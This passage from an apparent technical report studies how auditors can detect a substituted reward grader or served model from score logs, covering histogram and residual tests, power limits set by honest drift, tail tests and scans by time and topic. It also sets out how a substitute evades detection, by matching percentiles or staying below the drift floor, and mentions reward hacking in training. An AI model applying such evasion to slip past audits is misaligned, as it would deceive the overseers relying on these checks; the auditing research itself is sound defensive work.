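Here F⁻¹ turns a cumulative share back into a score on the declared grader's scale. The substitute's median score becomes the declared grader's median, its top 1 percent becomes the declared grader's top 1 percent, and so on. The two histograms are then the same apart from sampling error, and all three distances fall to about zero. Collecting more data would not make the substitute detectable from the overall histogram.

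Even when the score distributions match, the substitute still determines how responses are ranked. If the declared grader would score four responses 1, 2, 4 and 5, a substitute with the opposite preferences could score them 5, 4, 2 and 1. The histograms would be identical, but the response that should have the highest advantage would have the lowest.

Developers can also have an innocent reason to rescale. If they tuned the clipping limits or a length bonus for the old grader's scores, keeping the new scores on the same scale avoids retuning them. Often they would match only the mean and SD. That makes two bell curves identical, but real scores can have other shapes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examined one reward model's scores for 8,192 responses to each of several prompts, and found departures from the bell curve that remained after matching the mean and variance.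 Matching only the mean and SD may therefore leave a difference in shape that the auditor can find, while matching every percentile would not.

 That evidence is thin, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots only four prompts, all scored by the same model.

### What the histogram shows and what training uses

Comparing histograms mainly detects differences in the graders' average scores and spread. GRPO removes both when one grader scores a whole group. In the running example, a substitute that adds 0.5 SD to every score in a group produces a D of 0.197 but doesn't change what the model learns.

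The added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski write this as:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Suppose we add an offset c(x), which depends only on the prompt x, to the original score r(x, y) of each response y. Every comparison between responses to the same prompt stays the same, and so does every advantage. The usual way of training reward models on pairs doesn't determine c(x), so two models could agree on every pair and still have different score histograms.

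Such offsets can be large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the mean score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, then selected the top 30 percent of all responses. Across six reward models, the subtraction replaced 23 to 50 percent of the selected responses without changing the ranking of responses within any prompt.

Reordering responses within groups matters more for training, and it may not change the histogram. It can happen without a malicious substitute. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained a small reward model with the same configuration, the retrained versions disagreed about the order of 15 to 19 percent of response pairs within prompts. Models that disagree in this way can still have the same histogram.

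The rule for combining criteria can also change how responses rank. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) compares an ordinary points total with a reward that estimates quality from the pattern of verdicts. Even when both use the same verdicts, they can rank two responses differently if each response meets a criterion that the other fails.

A difference between score histograms can be good evidence that another grader was involved, but its size is a poor guide to the effect on the trained model, so a small difference doesn't mean the effect was small.

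### Single episodes within a group

The offset no longer cancels if the substitute scores only some of the responses in a group. In a group of eight, adding 0.5 SD to one response's score raises it by 0.44 SD relative to the group mean and lowers each of the others by 0.06 SD.

In the running example, with groups of eight, the 20,000 substituted episodes could be 2,500 complete groups. A constant offset would then not change any advantage. If the software instead picked the same number of episodes at random, they would fall in about 18,700 of the 125,000 groups, or 15 percent, and the offset would change the advantages in nearly all of those groups. The histogram of the whole log would be the same in both cases, apart from chance variation.

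Random selection mostly adds noise to training, because good and bad responses are equally likely to get the extra 0.5 SD. Selection by content is worse. If the software sends short responses to the substitute and long ones to the declared grader, short responses gain 0.5 SD over the long ones in the same group, and the model learns to write shorter answers even if neither grader gives higher scores for brevity. An auditor who has group identifiers and grader labels for even part of the log should therefore check whether groups were ever split between graders.

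### Comparing scores given the input

A more informative test compares each score with what the declared grader usually gives to similar inputs. The auditor fits a regression on part of the trusted stretch:

score = h(prompt, response length, task type) + residual

The function h gives the predicted score, and the residual is the logged score minus that prediction. The auditor computes residuals for the stretch under test and for trusted episodes that were not used to fit h, then compares the two sets with KS, energy distance or MMD. The trusted episodes must be held out because a regression fits its own data too closely, so their residuals would otherwise be unrealistically small.

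Comparing residuals removes differences that come only from the mix of prompts. If the later stretch has more easy tasks, the predicted scores rise along with the actual ones. It also reduces noise. If the regression explains half of the variance, the residuals have an SD of 0.71, so an offset of 0.5 equals 0.71 residual SDs. D rises from 0.197 to 0.276 and reaches the critical value with about 49 scores on each side instead of 95.

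Conditioning on the input can also expose a substitute whose score histogram matches the declared grader's. Suppose the declared grader gives 0.6 SD more to a response that is one SD longer than average, while the substitute ignores length. Both produce normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, so their histograms match. A regression on length fitted to the declared grader's scores leaves residuals with an SD of 0.8 for that grader and 1.17 for the substitute, because it predicts a length effect that the substitute's scores don't have. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D between the two sets of residuals is 0.09, which reaches the critical value with about 450 scores on each side.

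Testing whether the residuals vary with length requires far fewer scores. The residuals would fall by about 0.6 SD for each SD of length, and with 50 of the substitute's scores, the standard error of that slope would be about 0.14. The auditor should therefore check both the overall distribution of the residuals and how they vary with each input.

The best way to account for the prompt is to compare responses to the same prompt, as Gao and colleagues did. Some training logs allow this because the run repeats its prompts. The runs in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used 1,600 prompts, eight per step, so each prompt came back every 200 steps. If prompts don't recur, the auditor can use embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning, but these may predict scores poorly.

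The method needs a trusted stretch of the log and a record of the inputs. Length and task type may be enough for a basic version, but a hash isn't, because similar texts have unrelated hashes. The test can also miss differences that the chosen inputs don't capture. For example, if the substitute differs from the declared grader only in how it treats political slant, and nothing in the regression measures slant, the residuals may look normal. If the auditor includes time as a flexible input and fits the regression to the whole log, the regression can absorb the jump at the start of a substituted block, leaving no sign of it in the residuals.

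### When the model moves to new kinds of response

The regression describes the declared grader only on inputs like those in the trusted stretch, and training changes the responses. Suppose the trusted responses have 200 to 800 words and their scores rise by 0.1 SD for every 100 words, but length beyond 800 words does not raise the declared grader's scores. If the model later writes 1,500 words on average, a straight-line regression predicts scores that are 0.7 SD too high.

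The residuals would then average −0.7 SD even without a substitution, a larger shift than the 0.5 SD that the running example's substitute produces. If that substitute did score the later episodes, its offset would bring the average residual to −0.2 SD, so those episodes would look less suspicious than if the original model had scored them.

Length is easy to measure, but a model can also move to responses that the auditor didn't think to describe. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the model trained by the nearly constant judge gave one answer that contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and the outside evaluator scored it 0. A regression fitted before such answers appeared would have no basis for predicting how the declared grader would score them.

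Honest runs that reached the same stage of training with the same grader are the best reference, because they are more likely to contain the new kinds of response. Without them, the auditor can restrict the test to later responses that resemble the trusted ones. If 5 percent of 40,000 later responses still have 800 words or fewer, that leaves 2,000, enough to detect a complete substitution with an offset of 0.5 SD. But the test then covers only those responses, which may be unusual in other ways. Once the model normally writes 1,500 words, many of its short responses may be refusals or unfinished answers.

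## How small a substituted fraction can be detected

An auditor can detect a complete substitution from about a hundred scores. If the substitute scored only a random 2 percent of the episodes, the auditor needs far more scores, because nearly all of them are genuine. Past a certain point, extra scores stop helping because the declared grader's own scores also vary.

### From the fraction to a shift in the mean

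For a random share, the log is a mixture of the two graders' scores in the proportions 1 − f and f, and their means mix in the same way. Let μ and σ be the mean and SD of the declared grader's scores, and let the substitute score d SDs higher on average. Then:

mean of the log = (1 − f) · μ + f · (μ + d · σ) = μ + f · d · σ

The shift is f × d SDs. If both graders have the same SD, σ, the variance of the log is σ² · (1 + f(1 − f)d²), so the SD in the running example grows by only 0.24 percent.

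The auditor can't determine from the mean alone what fraction of episodes the substitute scored, because the shift in the mean depends only on the product of that fraction and d, the substitute's average offset. A shift of 0.01 SD could come from a substitute that scored 2 percent of the episodes 0.5 SD too high, or 20 percent of them 0.05 SD too high. To distinguish these cases, the auditor has to know d, for example by running the suspected substitute on similar responses.

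### A test with 100,000 scores on each side

Suppose the auditor draws 100,000 scores at random from the running example's log and has another 100,000 from earlier runs that the declared grader certainly scored. If the scores are independent and there is no drift, the standard error of the difference between the two means is:

√(1/100,000 + 1/100,000) = 0.0045 SD

The expected shift of 0.01 SD is 2.2 times the standard error. A one-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate flags the log when the observed shift exceeds 1.645 standard errors, so it detects the substitution about 72 percent of the time. If the auditor doesn't know whether the substitute scores higher or lower, the test has to be two-sided and detects it only 61 percent of the time.

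The KS test does worse on the same data. A complete substitution produces a gap of 0.197 between the cumulative curves, so a 2 percent substitution produces one of about 0.0039, which is below the critical value of 0.0061 for two samples of 100,000. The auditor would need about 240,000 scores in each sample to bring the critical value down to the expected gap. Because the KS test is sensitive to differences of any shape, it has less power to detect a simple shift.

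Adding logged scores without adding trusted ones soon stops helping. Comparing all 1,000,000 logged scores with the same 100,000 trusted ones raises power to 91 percent. An infinitely long log would raise it only to 94 percent, because the uncertainty in the trusted mean would remain.

For two samples of equal size, the number of scores needed in each for 80 percent power is about:

n = 12.4 / (f · d)²

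That gives 124,000 scores for f = 2 percent and 495,000 for f = 1 percent. Halving the fraction quadruples the data required.

### Scores from the same group

These figures assume independent scores, but GRPO scores several responses to the same prompt, and an easy prompt tends to raise all of them. If groups have m responses and the correlation between scores in a group is ρ, the variance of the mean grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

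1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4.5, so 100,000 scores carry as much information about the mean as 22,000 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.0045 to 0.0095 SD, z falls to 1.05, and power falls from 72 to 28 percent.

The correlation helps if both samples contain the same prompts. The auditor can then subtract each prompt's trusted mean score from its mean score under test, which cancels the effect of the prompt's difficulty. If the prompt accounts for all of the correlation, the standard error drops to 0.0032 SD and power rises to 94 percent. But the model usually improves between two passes over the same prompts, so the comparison works best when the trusted scores come from the same stage of another run.

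### The floor set by honest variation

The running example allows the mean to drift by up to 0.02 SD even when the declared grader scored every episode. A test that respects this range can flag the log only if its mean lies above the range by more than chance would explain. Writing b for the largest honest drift and SE for the standard error, the smallest fraction that the test detects 80 percent of the time is:

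f_min = (b + 2.49 · SE) / d

More data shrinks SE but does not change b, so f_min approaches b/d as the samples grow. With b = 0.02 and d = 0.5, that limit is 4 percent. The table applies the formula with d = 0.5, for a log that happens not to have drifted.

| Scores in each sample | Independent, no drift allowed | Groups of eight, no drift allowed | Groups of eight, drift up to 0.02 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
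| 10,000 | 7.0% | 14.9% | 18.9% |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

The running example's substitute scored 2 percent of the episodes, so a test on the whole log's mean can't reliably detect it, however large the log is. If the mean can also drift down by 0.02 SD, that drift could hide a substitute that scored up to 8 percent of the episodes.

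If an auditor tests against a single baseline and ignores drift, false alarms become more common as the number of scores grows. With groups of eight, an honest log that has drifted up by 0.02 SD triggers a false alarm 16 percent of the time with 10,000 scores on each side, 68 percent of the time with 100,000, and almost always with a million.

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in audits of coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code for a customer. The provider may switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning or add its own instructions without changing the model. On average over six set-ups with openly available models, testing against only the default configuration produced false accusations in 23.7 percent of audits of honest providers with one batch of tasks, and 37.0 percent with four. When the test allowed for every authorised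 configuration, the rate never exceeded 3.9 percent.

Widening the tolerance around the default until every honest configuration passed did not work either. Lu and colleagues tried this on a service claiming to use Qwen3.5-27B, and the test detected none of three altered versions of the model. Three of the honest configurations were further from the default than the altered versions were, with median distances of 4.6 to 13.5 standardised units compared with 1.7 to 3.1.

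The auditor can lower the floor only by reducing the drift, b, relative to the substitute's offset, d. Adjusting for the mix of prompts may do this. If it removes half of the drift and leaves the offset intact, the floor falls from 4 to 2 percent. Making the scores less noisy doesn't help on its own. If a regression on response length shrinks the SD, the drift and the offset both grow by the same factor when measured in the new SDs, so their ratio stays the same.

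Changing the test statistic doesn't necessarily help either. A drift of 0.02 SD produces a KS gap of 0.008, which is again 4 percent of the gap from a complete substitution. When drift and substitution move the scores in the same way, they are about equally hard to tell apart with any statistic. A different statistic helps when the substitute changes the distribution in a way that drift alone does not.

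### Rare scores far from the rest

A substitute might agree with the declared grader on most inputs and differ by a lot on a few. If it scored only 200 episodes in a log of a million, an average of 3 SD higher than the declared grader would have, the mean would rise by 0.0006 SD. That is less than the mean's standard error of 0.001 SD, so a test on the mean would have only about 15 percent power, even without drift. Counting very high scores works much better. The table assumes bell-shaped scores with an SD of 1.

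| Scores more than this far above the mean | Expected from the declared grader | Added by the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 SD | 1,350 | 100 |
| 4 SD | 32 | 32 |
| 5 SD | 0.3 | 4.6 |

The substituted scores average 3 SD, but the evidence is strongest further out, where the declared grader gives almost no scores. Substituting 0.02 percent of the scores doubles the number above 4 SD, from 32 to about 63. Chance would change that number by only about 6, and an upward drift of 0.02 SD in the whole log would add about 3. In this case the auditor can therefore detect a substituted fraction that is 1/200 of the smallest detectable from the mean.

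The auditor doesn't know how far out to set the cut-off, so higher criticism tries many. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, took the idea from John Tukey. In his lecture notes, Tukey described a young psychologist who was proud of 11 significant results out of 250 tests, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average at the 5 percent level. He proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising.

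To apply this to a log, the auditor first gives each score a p-value, the share of trusted scores that are at least as high. If the declared grader scored everything, 1 percent of the p-values should fall below 0.01, 0.1 percent below 0.001, and so on. Let S(α) be the actual share at or below α in a log of n scores. The higher criticism statistic is the largest standardised excess over all small values of α:

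HC = max √n · (S(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α))

In the example, the cut-off at 4 SD gives about 5.6 and the cut-off at 5 SD about 8.5. A single extreme score can also produce a high HC, so the auditor should compare HC with its values in honest stretches of the same length. Searching for scores that are too low requires a second pass with p-values from the lower tail.

Donoho and Jin analysed mixtures with fewer than about √n unusual items, or 1,000 in a log of a million scores. Ingster had already established the detection boundary for such mixtures, the smallest deviation that any test can detect as the sample grows. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism works everywhere above this boundary without requiring the fraction or the size of the deviation as inputs. A test that uses only the highest score needs a deviation larger than the boundary when there are more than about n^(1/4) unusual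 items, or roughly 30 in a million.

The boundary understates the deviation needed for detection in a log of ordinary size. For 200 substituted episodes in a million, the formula gives a deviation of about 1.8 SD. Donoho and Jin identify twice that distance from the mean as the best place to look for a deviation of this size, but the substitute would add only about 7 scores beyond that point to an expected 159, well within the chance variation of 13. A deviation of around 3 SD is a more realistic requirement.

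Higher criticism is poorly suited to the running example. The 20,000 substituted episodes are far more than 1,000, and an offset of 0.5 SD leaves most of their scores in the middle of the distribution. The substitution raises the number of scores above 3 SD from 1,350 to about 1,447, an excess of 2.6 times the chance variation, but it raises the mean of the million scores by ten times its standard error. Without drift, the mean would therefore be a much better statistic.

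Real scores are often not bell-shaped, but the method can still work. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extended the theory to a much wider class of distributions and showed that higher criticism remains optimal under mild conditions. Sums and averages have the same weakness outside grading. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) simulated detecting a hidden statistical pattern in text after human edits had removed part of it, and found that rules that add up the evidence missed cases that a test on the shape of the distribution could still detect.

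### Practical limits of a tail test

The p-values at the extreme end have to come from trusted scores, and few of those are that extreme. If the declared grader gives 32 scores in a million above the cut-off, a baseline of 100,000 contains about three of them, too few for a reliable estimate. Fitting a bell curve to the rest and extrapolating would be risky, because small departures from the curve can change the number of extreme scores severalfold.

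Many logs also have no tail to examine. A judge that grades from 1 to 7 can't give a response a score 3 SD above the mean if the mean is 6. Clipping also removes extreme scores. The auditor can sometimes get round this by testing the residuals from a regression on the inputs, because a grade of 7 that is common overall may be very unusual for an unfinished answer.

Honest variation also affects the tails, mainly through the spread. If the SD of the declared grader's scores rises by 5 percent, the expected number above 4 SD grows from 32 to 70, slightly more than with the substitute. But the wider spread would also put about 70 scores below −4 SD, whereas a substitute that only scores too high leaves about 32 there. The auditor should therefore check whether a single honest setting could produce both tails and the mean.

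Lu and colleagues built their method around this requirement. They compare several kinds of evidence with each authorised configuration separately, combine the results for that configuration, and accept the provider's claim only if at least one configuration fits all the evidence. Otherwise a dishonest provider could pass each test by matching a different configuration. The method kept false accusations within its limit in all 18 settings they tried, though no single kind of evidence detected every substitute.

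### When the data requirement grows more slowly

The rule that halving f quadruples the data holds for shifts in the mean. A substitute that sometimes gives a score the declared grader almost never gives is easier to detect. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call such a response a tell. If a fraction q of the substitute's scores are tells, the number of episodes needed to catch at least one with probability 1 − δ is about:

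m = ln(1/δ) / (f · q)

If 2 percent of episodes are scored by the substitute (f) and 10 percent of its scores are tells (q), meaning scores the declared grader almost never gives, an auditor needs about 1,500 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one tell. Halving f to 1 percent doubles this to 3,000. The false-alarm rate over 1,500 episodes stays below 5 percent if the declared grader produces a tell less than about once in 30,000 episodes. Confirming that requires around 90,000 trusted scores with no tells.

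Zhang and colleagues tested the idea for auditing companies that sell access to language models. They asked 17 models for random numbers or strings, which different models make up in different ways, and mixed the answers in known proportions. For the typical distinguishable pair, telling mixed batches from honest ones took about 64 answers when 5 percent came from the substitute, 32 at 10 percent, 16 at 20 percent and 8 at 40 percent. The version they recommend for audits fixes in advance how often the honest model is expected to give telltale answers. This controls false alarms better but brings back the quadratic growth in the number of answers needed. With 80 answers, 30 percent of them from the substitute, it had an average power of 85 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent. Those averages cover the 218 of 272 pairs that were distinguishable enough. The remaining pairs included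 closely related models, such as those from the same family.

Tells also give an estimate of f itself. If the declared grader produces tells at rate a, the substitute at rate q and the log at rate t, then:

f = (t − a) / (q − a)

When the substitute was among the models sampled beforehand, this estimate was typically off by about 0.04. For an unknown substitute, the auditor doesn't know q, but setting q to 1 gives the smallest fraction that could explain the data.

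In the running example, the declared grader places 40.1 percent of its scores more than 0.25 SD above the mean, and the log has 40.5 percent in that range. The formula with q = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.66 percent on the substituted fraction, which is actually 2 percent. An upward drift of 0.02 SD in the declared grader's scores would raise the share to 40.9 percent without any substitution, so an auditor who allows for drift can't rule out that no scores were substituted.

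### Experiments on mixed traffic

No published experiment measures these limits on a training log, but several have mixed the output of two language models and tried to detect the mixture. Cai and colleagues ran 100 simulated audits at each fraction, using the same kind of Wikipedia prompts and short answers as Gao and colleagues. In these audits, the test's power fell to its false-alarm rate when 20 percent of the text came from an 8-bit copy. With the smaller models in the study, power stayed below 20 percent even when all the text came from the 8-bit copy.

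Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, made better use of a similar budget by building a separate reference for each prompt. The auditor sends each of 100 prompts to the provider once and runs the genuine model on it 100 times. The auditor then scores every answer by how unexpected its words are to the genuine model and finds where the provider's answer ranks among the 100 genuine ones. If the provider runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. A standard test measures how uneven they are.

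The experiments raised the substituted fraction from 0 to 100 percent and recorded the area under the resulting power curve. A test that missed every fraction below 36 percent and caught every fraction above it would score 0.64. A test that flagged 5 percent of batches at random would score 0.05. The table gives the areas for compressed copies of three models, next to those of an MMD test and a KS test.

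| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

None of the tests worked on the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. A hidden instruction telling the model to ignore its safety training was much easier to detect, with areas between 0.86 and 0.90 for the rank-based test. The KS test used the same numbers as the rank-based test but pooled them across prompts, and it did worse on every compressed copy. An auditor who pools all the scores in a log could have the same problem, because differences between prompts can hide a difference between graders.

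Zhu and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the provider's settings. *API-TAIL* shows that detection is much harder without that knowledge. It adapted the rank-based test and the MMD test to the same range of honest configurations it used to set its own threshold, and gave each test 200 requests with short answers. When 10 percent of the answers came from a substitute, both tests had zero power. In a separate check on one of the two claimed models, with sampling closer to the MMD test's original design, that test still detected nothing when the substitute supplied 25 percent of the answers.

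*API-TAIL* removes the variation that all the answers share before it looks for outliers. It measures how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, then adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch as a whole looks typical. A provider's honest choice of settings tends to shift all the answers together, so this adjustment removes much of its effect. It then counts the answers that remain more than 3 SD too surprising, and flags the provider if the count exceeds a threshold between 5 and 8 out of 200, depending on the claimed model and the type of request.

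The table gives the power at 200 requests when a tenth of the answers came from the substitute. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and fixed settings, while long ones had up to 400 tokens and the provider's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
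| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Across 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the claimed model's predecessor. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the power to detect it from 0.33 to 0.62 on short answers from the outside provider, and from 0.69 to 0.93 on long ones. With a substituted fraction of 5 percent and 200 requests, the power was only 0.09 on short answers and 0.19 on long ones.

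Sending more requests did not improve detection for long answers from the developer's platform. Power stayed at or below 0.07 at every substituted fraction up to 25 percent and every budget up to 400 requests. Both deployments offered the same model, so whether an audit finds a substitute can depend on how the company runs it.

Much of the success comes from adjusting for temperature. Without the adjustment, a single threshold had to cover every honest temperature, and power against the main substitutes fell to zero in three of the four combinations of claimed model and answer length.

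### From whole texts to single scores

These auditors see whole texts and can run the claimed model as often as they like, whereas the auditor of a score log has only the scores and can't run the declared grader. An exact equivalent of the rank-based test would need 100 scores from the declared grader for each prompt. If a prompt had already appeared twice in the log, in groups of eight responses, the log would supply only 16, all for responses written by earlier versions of the model being trained.

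The log makes up for this with far more episodes. In a batch of 200 answers, a substitute that writes 2 percent of them writes about four, fewer than the smallest threshold in *API-TAIL*. The same share of a million-episode log is 20,000 scores. Averaging over that many scores can reveal a difference between two graders that would be too small to detect in a few hundred, as long as the difference is larger than the honest drift.

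Removing the shared variation first can also work on a log. The auditor would subtract the mean of the stretch under test from its scores, which removes a uniform drift of any size, and then count extreme scores. The 200 episodes scored 3 SD too high would still stand out, because they barely affect the mean. In the running example, though, the subtraction removes the shift that the auditor is looking for. The number of scores above 3 SD would then exceed the expected 1,350 by only about 50, or 1.4 times the chance variation. If the 20,000 substituted episodes are scattered at random, neither the mean nor the tail of the whole log is enough to detect them. The auditor has a better chance if they are concentrated in a part of the log where f is well above 4 percent.

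## Searching by time and by type of task

In the running example, the substitution raises the mean score of a block of 20,000 episodes by 0.5 SD, but raises the mean of the whole log by only 0.01 SD. The auditor doesn't know where the block is, so finding it requires many tests, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Scanning for a block

The simplest search slides a window along the log and computes the mean score at each position. The mean of 20,000 independent scores has a standard error of 0.007 SD, so a shift of 0.5 SD is about 70 standard errors. If only half of the window falls inside the block, the shift is 0.25 SD, which is still easy to detect. A window much longer than the block dilutes the shift, and a much shorter one gives a noisy mean.

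A cumulative sum avoids choosing a window length. The auditor subtracts the expected mean from each score and keeps a running total. Over a million genuine scores with no drift, the total wanders by about 1,000 SD. Across the block it climbs by 20,000 × 0.5, or 10,000 SD, which appears on a graph as a steep straight section. E. S. Page's version of 1954 returns to zero whenever the evidence runs the other way:

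S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the score of episode t, μ is the expected mean, and k is an allowance, usually half the shift the auditor wants to find. With k = 0.25, an honest drift of 0.02 SD doesn't accumulate. An alarm threshold of about 28 gives a roughly 5 percent chance of a false alarm over a million independent scores, and S would cross it after about 110 substituted episodes. If scores come in groups of eight with a correlation of 0.5, the auditor can sum group means instead, and the alarm takes about 55 groups, or 440 episodes.

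The auditor can also test every possible interval. A log of a million episodes has about 500 billion of them, but they overlap so heavily that the search costs less than this number suggests. Köhne and Mies (2025), in *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem*, review the theory of such scans. For an interval I, the statistic is the absolute sum of the deviations divided by the square root of the interval's length. In n scores without any shift, the largest value over all intervals is about √(2 log n), or 5.3 for a million scores. To stand out, a block of length l and shift μ (in SDs) therefore needs:

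μ² · l > 2 log n

A shift of 0.5 SD must again last about 110 episodes to be detectable, roughly a ten-thousandth of the log. The condition is stricter than necessary for long blocks, because the many short intervals determine the threshold. Dümbgen and Spokoiny lowered the right-hand side to 2 log(en/l) by using a threshold that depends on length. For a block of 20,000 episodes, this reduces the smallest detectable shift from 0.037 to 0.022 SD, which is about the size of the honest drift.

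These thresholds assume bell-shaped noise. Köhne and Mies prove that the length-dependent scan can raise false alarms even when the noise has only slightly heavier tails. A common remedy is to ignore short intervals, but this makes short blocks harder to detect. Köhne and Mies instead divide each interval's statistic by a factor that depends on its length, and set thresholds with a bootstrap (repeated simulation from the data's own noise) that allows for dependent scores and changing variance. An auditor with enough honest runs can use a simpler method: run the same scan on each one and set thresholds from the largest values.

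The scan should match the suspected cause. After an outage the declared grader returns, so the scores before and after the affected block should follow the same pattern. *Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics* (2026) points out that an interval scan uses this fact, whereas ordinary change-point detection lets the levels before and after the interval differ. Change-point detection therefore suits a new judge version better if that version stays in use until the end of the run.

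A grader changes at a particular time, so the auditor should also sort episodes by when they were scored. Sorting by training step instead can blur the edges of a block. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, preferred a set-up in which training can run up to eight steps ahead of the software that writes the responses.

### A new grader or a better model

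A scan designed for a constant mean fails on a training log, because training raises the scores. If scores rise steadily by 1 SD over the million episodes and the auditor subtracts the mean of the whole log, the cumulative sum falls to about −125,000 SD by the halfway point and then climbs back. The block's 10,000 SD adds only a small kink to that curve. In *Multiscale Jump Testing and Estimation Under Complex Temporal Dynamics*, Wu and Zhou (2019) warn that methods built for constant levels typically flag many spurious jumps when the series changes smoothly.

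Wu and Zhou's own method uses a filter whose output is nearly zero where the trend is smooth and roughly the size of the jump where the scores jump. A basic version compares the means of two short windows on either side of a point in time. With 2,000 scores in each window, the steady rise contributes only 0.002 SD to the difference, while the start of the block contributes 0.5 SD, about 16 standard errors if the scores are independent. With 100,000 scores in each window, the rise contributes 0.1 SD, and so does the block, because it fills only part of its window. The best window length isn't known in advance, so they take the strongest result over many lengths and adjust the threshold to account for trying so many.

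*Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) tests only for changes large enough to matter. For a score log, the auditor could subtract the expected learning curve and then set the threshold at the honest drift of 0.02 SD.

The learning curve itself can be quite predictable. Khatri and colleagues modelled the pass rate R on held-out maths problems as a function of the computing power C spent on training:

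R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the eventual ceiling, C_mid the amount of computing at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B the steepness. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run, leaving out the very beginning, and when extended to 100,000 it closely matched the results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that predictions for maths were reliable up to twice the amount of computing used for the fit, but that those for coding and planning varied more. An auditor could fit such a curve to the scores outside a suspicious stretch and see how far the scores inside it depart from the curve. The fit would probably be worse than in these studies, because they measured progress on fixed sets of questions, while the prompts in a training log keep changing.

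Scores also jump in some honest runs, though. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a jump in performance at step 8,200 of 10,400, when the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. A longer limit can raise scores before the model has learned anything, because a response the software cuts off may earn zero even if its reasoning was sound. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), other developers raised the limit in several planned stages, and one of their models improved at each stage. A log from such a run would contain several honest jumps, all on dates the developer can document.

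Other jumps match no recorded event. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by abrupt rises in the share of training problems solved, in two families of models and on several kinds of coding task. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically for runs that mix short and long problems. The model masters one length, scores almost nothing on the next for a while, and then improves quickly. Such a jump should appear only in tasks the model had been failing. A substitute that adds 0.5 SD to every score also raises scores on tasks the model already did well, unless those scores were at the top of the scale.

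Reward hacking is harder to rule out by date. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the step at which it becomes dominant varies substantially, even between repeated runs of the same recipe. If an earlier run had no rise at that point, that is therefore weak evidence that a new grader caused the rise in this run. The speed of the change is more useful. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, exploits spread over roughly 100 steps, or about 51,000 episodes at the 512 responses per step that DeepSeek used. A change of grader can take effect between one episode and the next. Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. It outperformed general coding agents, so an auditor might use something similar to look for an exploit near the jump.

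In some pipelines, the auditor can look for a jump in scores among responses from a single version of the model, which learning can't explain. DeepSeek's software, for example, generated 8,192 responses at a time with one version, then divided them into 16 batches for training. With 16 responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the difference in mean score between the two halves of such a set has a standard error of about 0.064 SD, so a shift of 0.5 SD halfway through would be nearly eight standard errors. However, long responses tend to finish last and may score differently even if the reward model wasn't replaced, so the auditor should compare the set with others from the same run. The method doesn't work for the pipeline that Khatri and colleagues recommend, which gives the model new weights while it is still generating responses.

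### Searching by topic

A substitute that scores only certain content may never produce a block. Suppose it scored 1,000 of the 5,000 episodes in one topic and raised each score by 2 SD. The mean of the whole log would rise by 1,000 × 2 / 1,000,000, or 0.002 SD, which is a tenth of the honest drift. The topic's mean would rise by 1,000 × 2 / 5,000, or 0.4 SD. That is about 28 standard errors if the scores are independent (standard error 0.014 SD), or 13 if they come in groups of eight (0.03 SD). The topic's SD would also grow from 1 to 1.28, because a fifth of its scores would have a higher mean.

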